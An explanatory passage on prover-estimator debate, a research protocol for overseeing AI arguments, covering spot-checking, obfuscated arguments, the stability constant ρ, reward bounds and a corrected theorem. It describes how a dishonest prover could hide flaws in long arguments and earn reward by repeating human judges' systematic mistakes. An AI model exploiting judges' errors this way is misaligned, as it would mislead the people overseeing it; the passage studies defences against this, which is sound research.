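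Checking a few steps at random works only if a false conclusion requires many mistakes. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 20 steps finds the flaw 2% of the time. If a false conclusion required at least 100 wrong steps, the same check would find a mistake about 88% of the time.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their protocol, a prover called Alice breaks her claim into a few smaller ones, and an estimator called Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice chooses one, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. This continues until a claim is small enough for a person to judge. Alice gets a larger reward for exposing larger errors in Bob's probabilities, and loses if she gets the direction wrong.

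Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the range that must contain its smallest factor into ten parts and claims, for each part, that the factor isn't there. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know either, she can only guess. Suppose she picks a claim, says 90% is too low, and the truth about that claim then comes out. She gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Bob can still reject her overall claim, because he is certain that one of the ten parts contains a factor.

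Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average reward using an amount of computation comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed minimum reward whatever Bob does, under two assumptions. The first is that she can answer every smaller claim in her argument correctly. The second is that the argument is stable, so small errors in the smaller claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. Specifically, if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most ρ × ε, for some constant ρ.

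For example, suppose that two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and we conclude that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true at once, ρ can be as high as 10, because one error is enough to overturn it. Long chains of reasoning, such as many mathematical proofs, can therefore be less stable than conclusions based on many independent pieces of evidence.

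If the only arguments Alice can find for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. This lowers s in the approval formula to keep f low. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks quickly as arguments get deeper. For an argument with d levels, it is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5. The bound on Bob's computation grows with the square of that denominator, so the computation needed to check an argument rises quickly with its depth.

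An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the six authors found and fixed the problem, and the corrected proof is in the July 2026 version. The theorem treats the person's verdict on the last, smallest claim as the truth. If people consistently get some of those small claims wrong, Alice can still earn a reward for repeating their mistakes.
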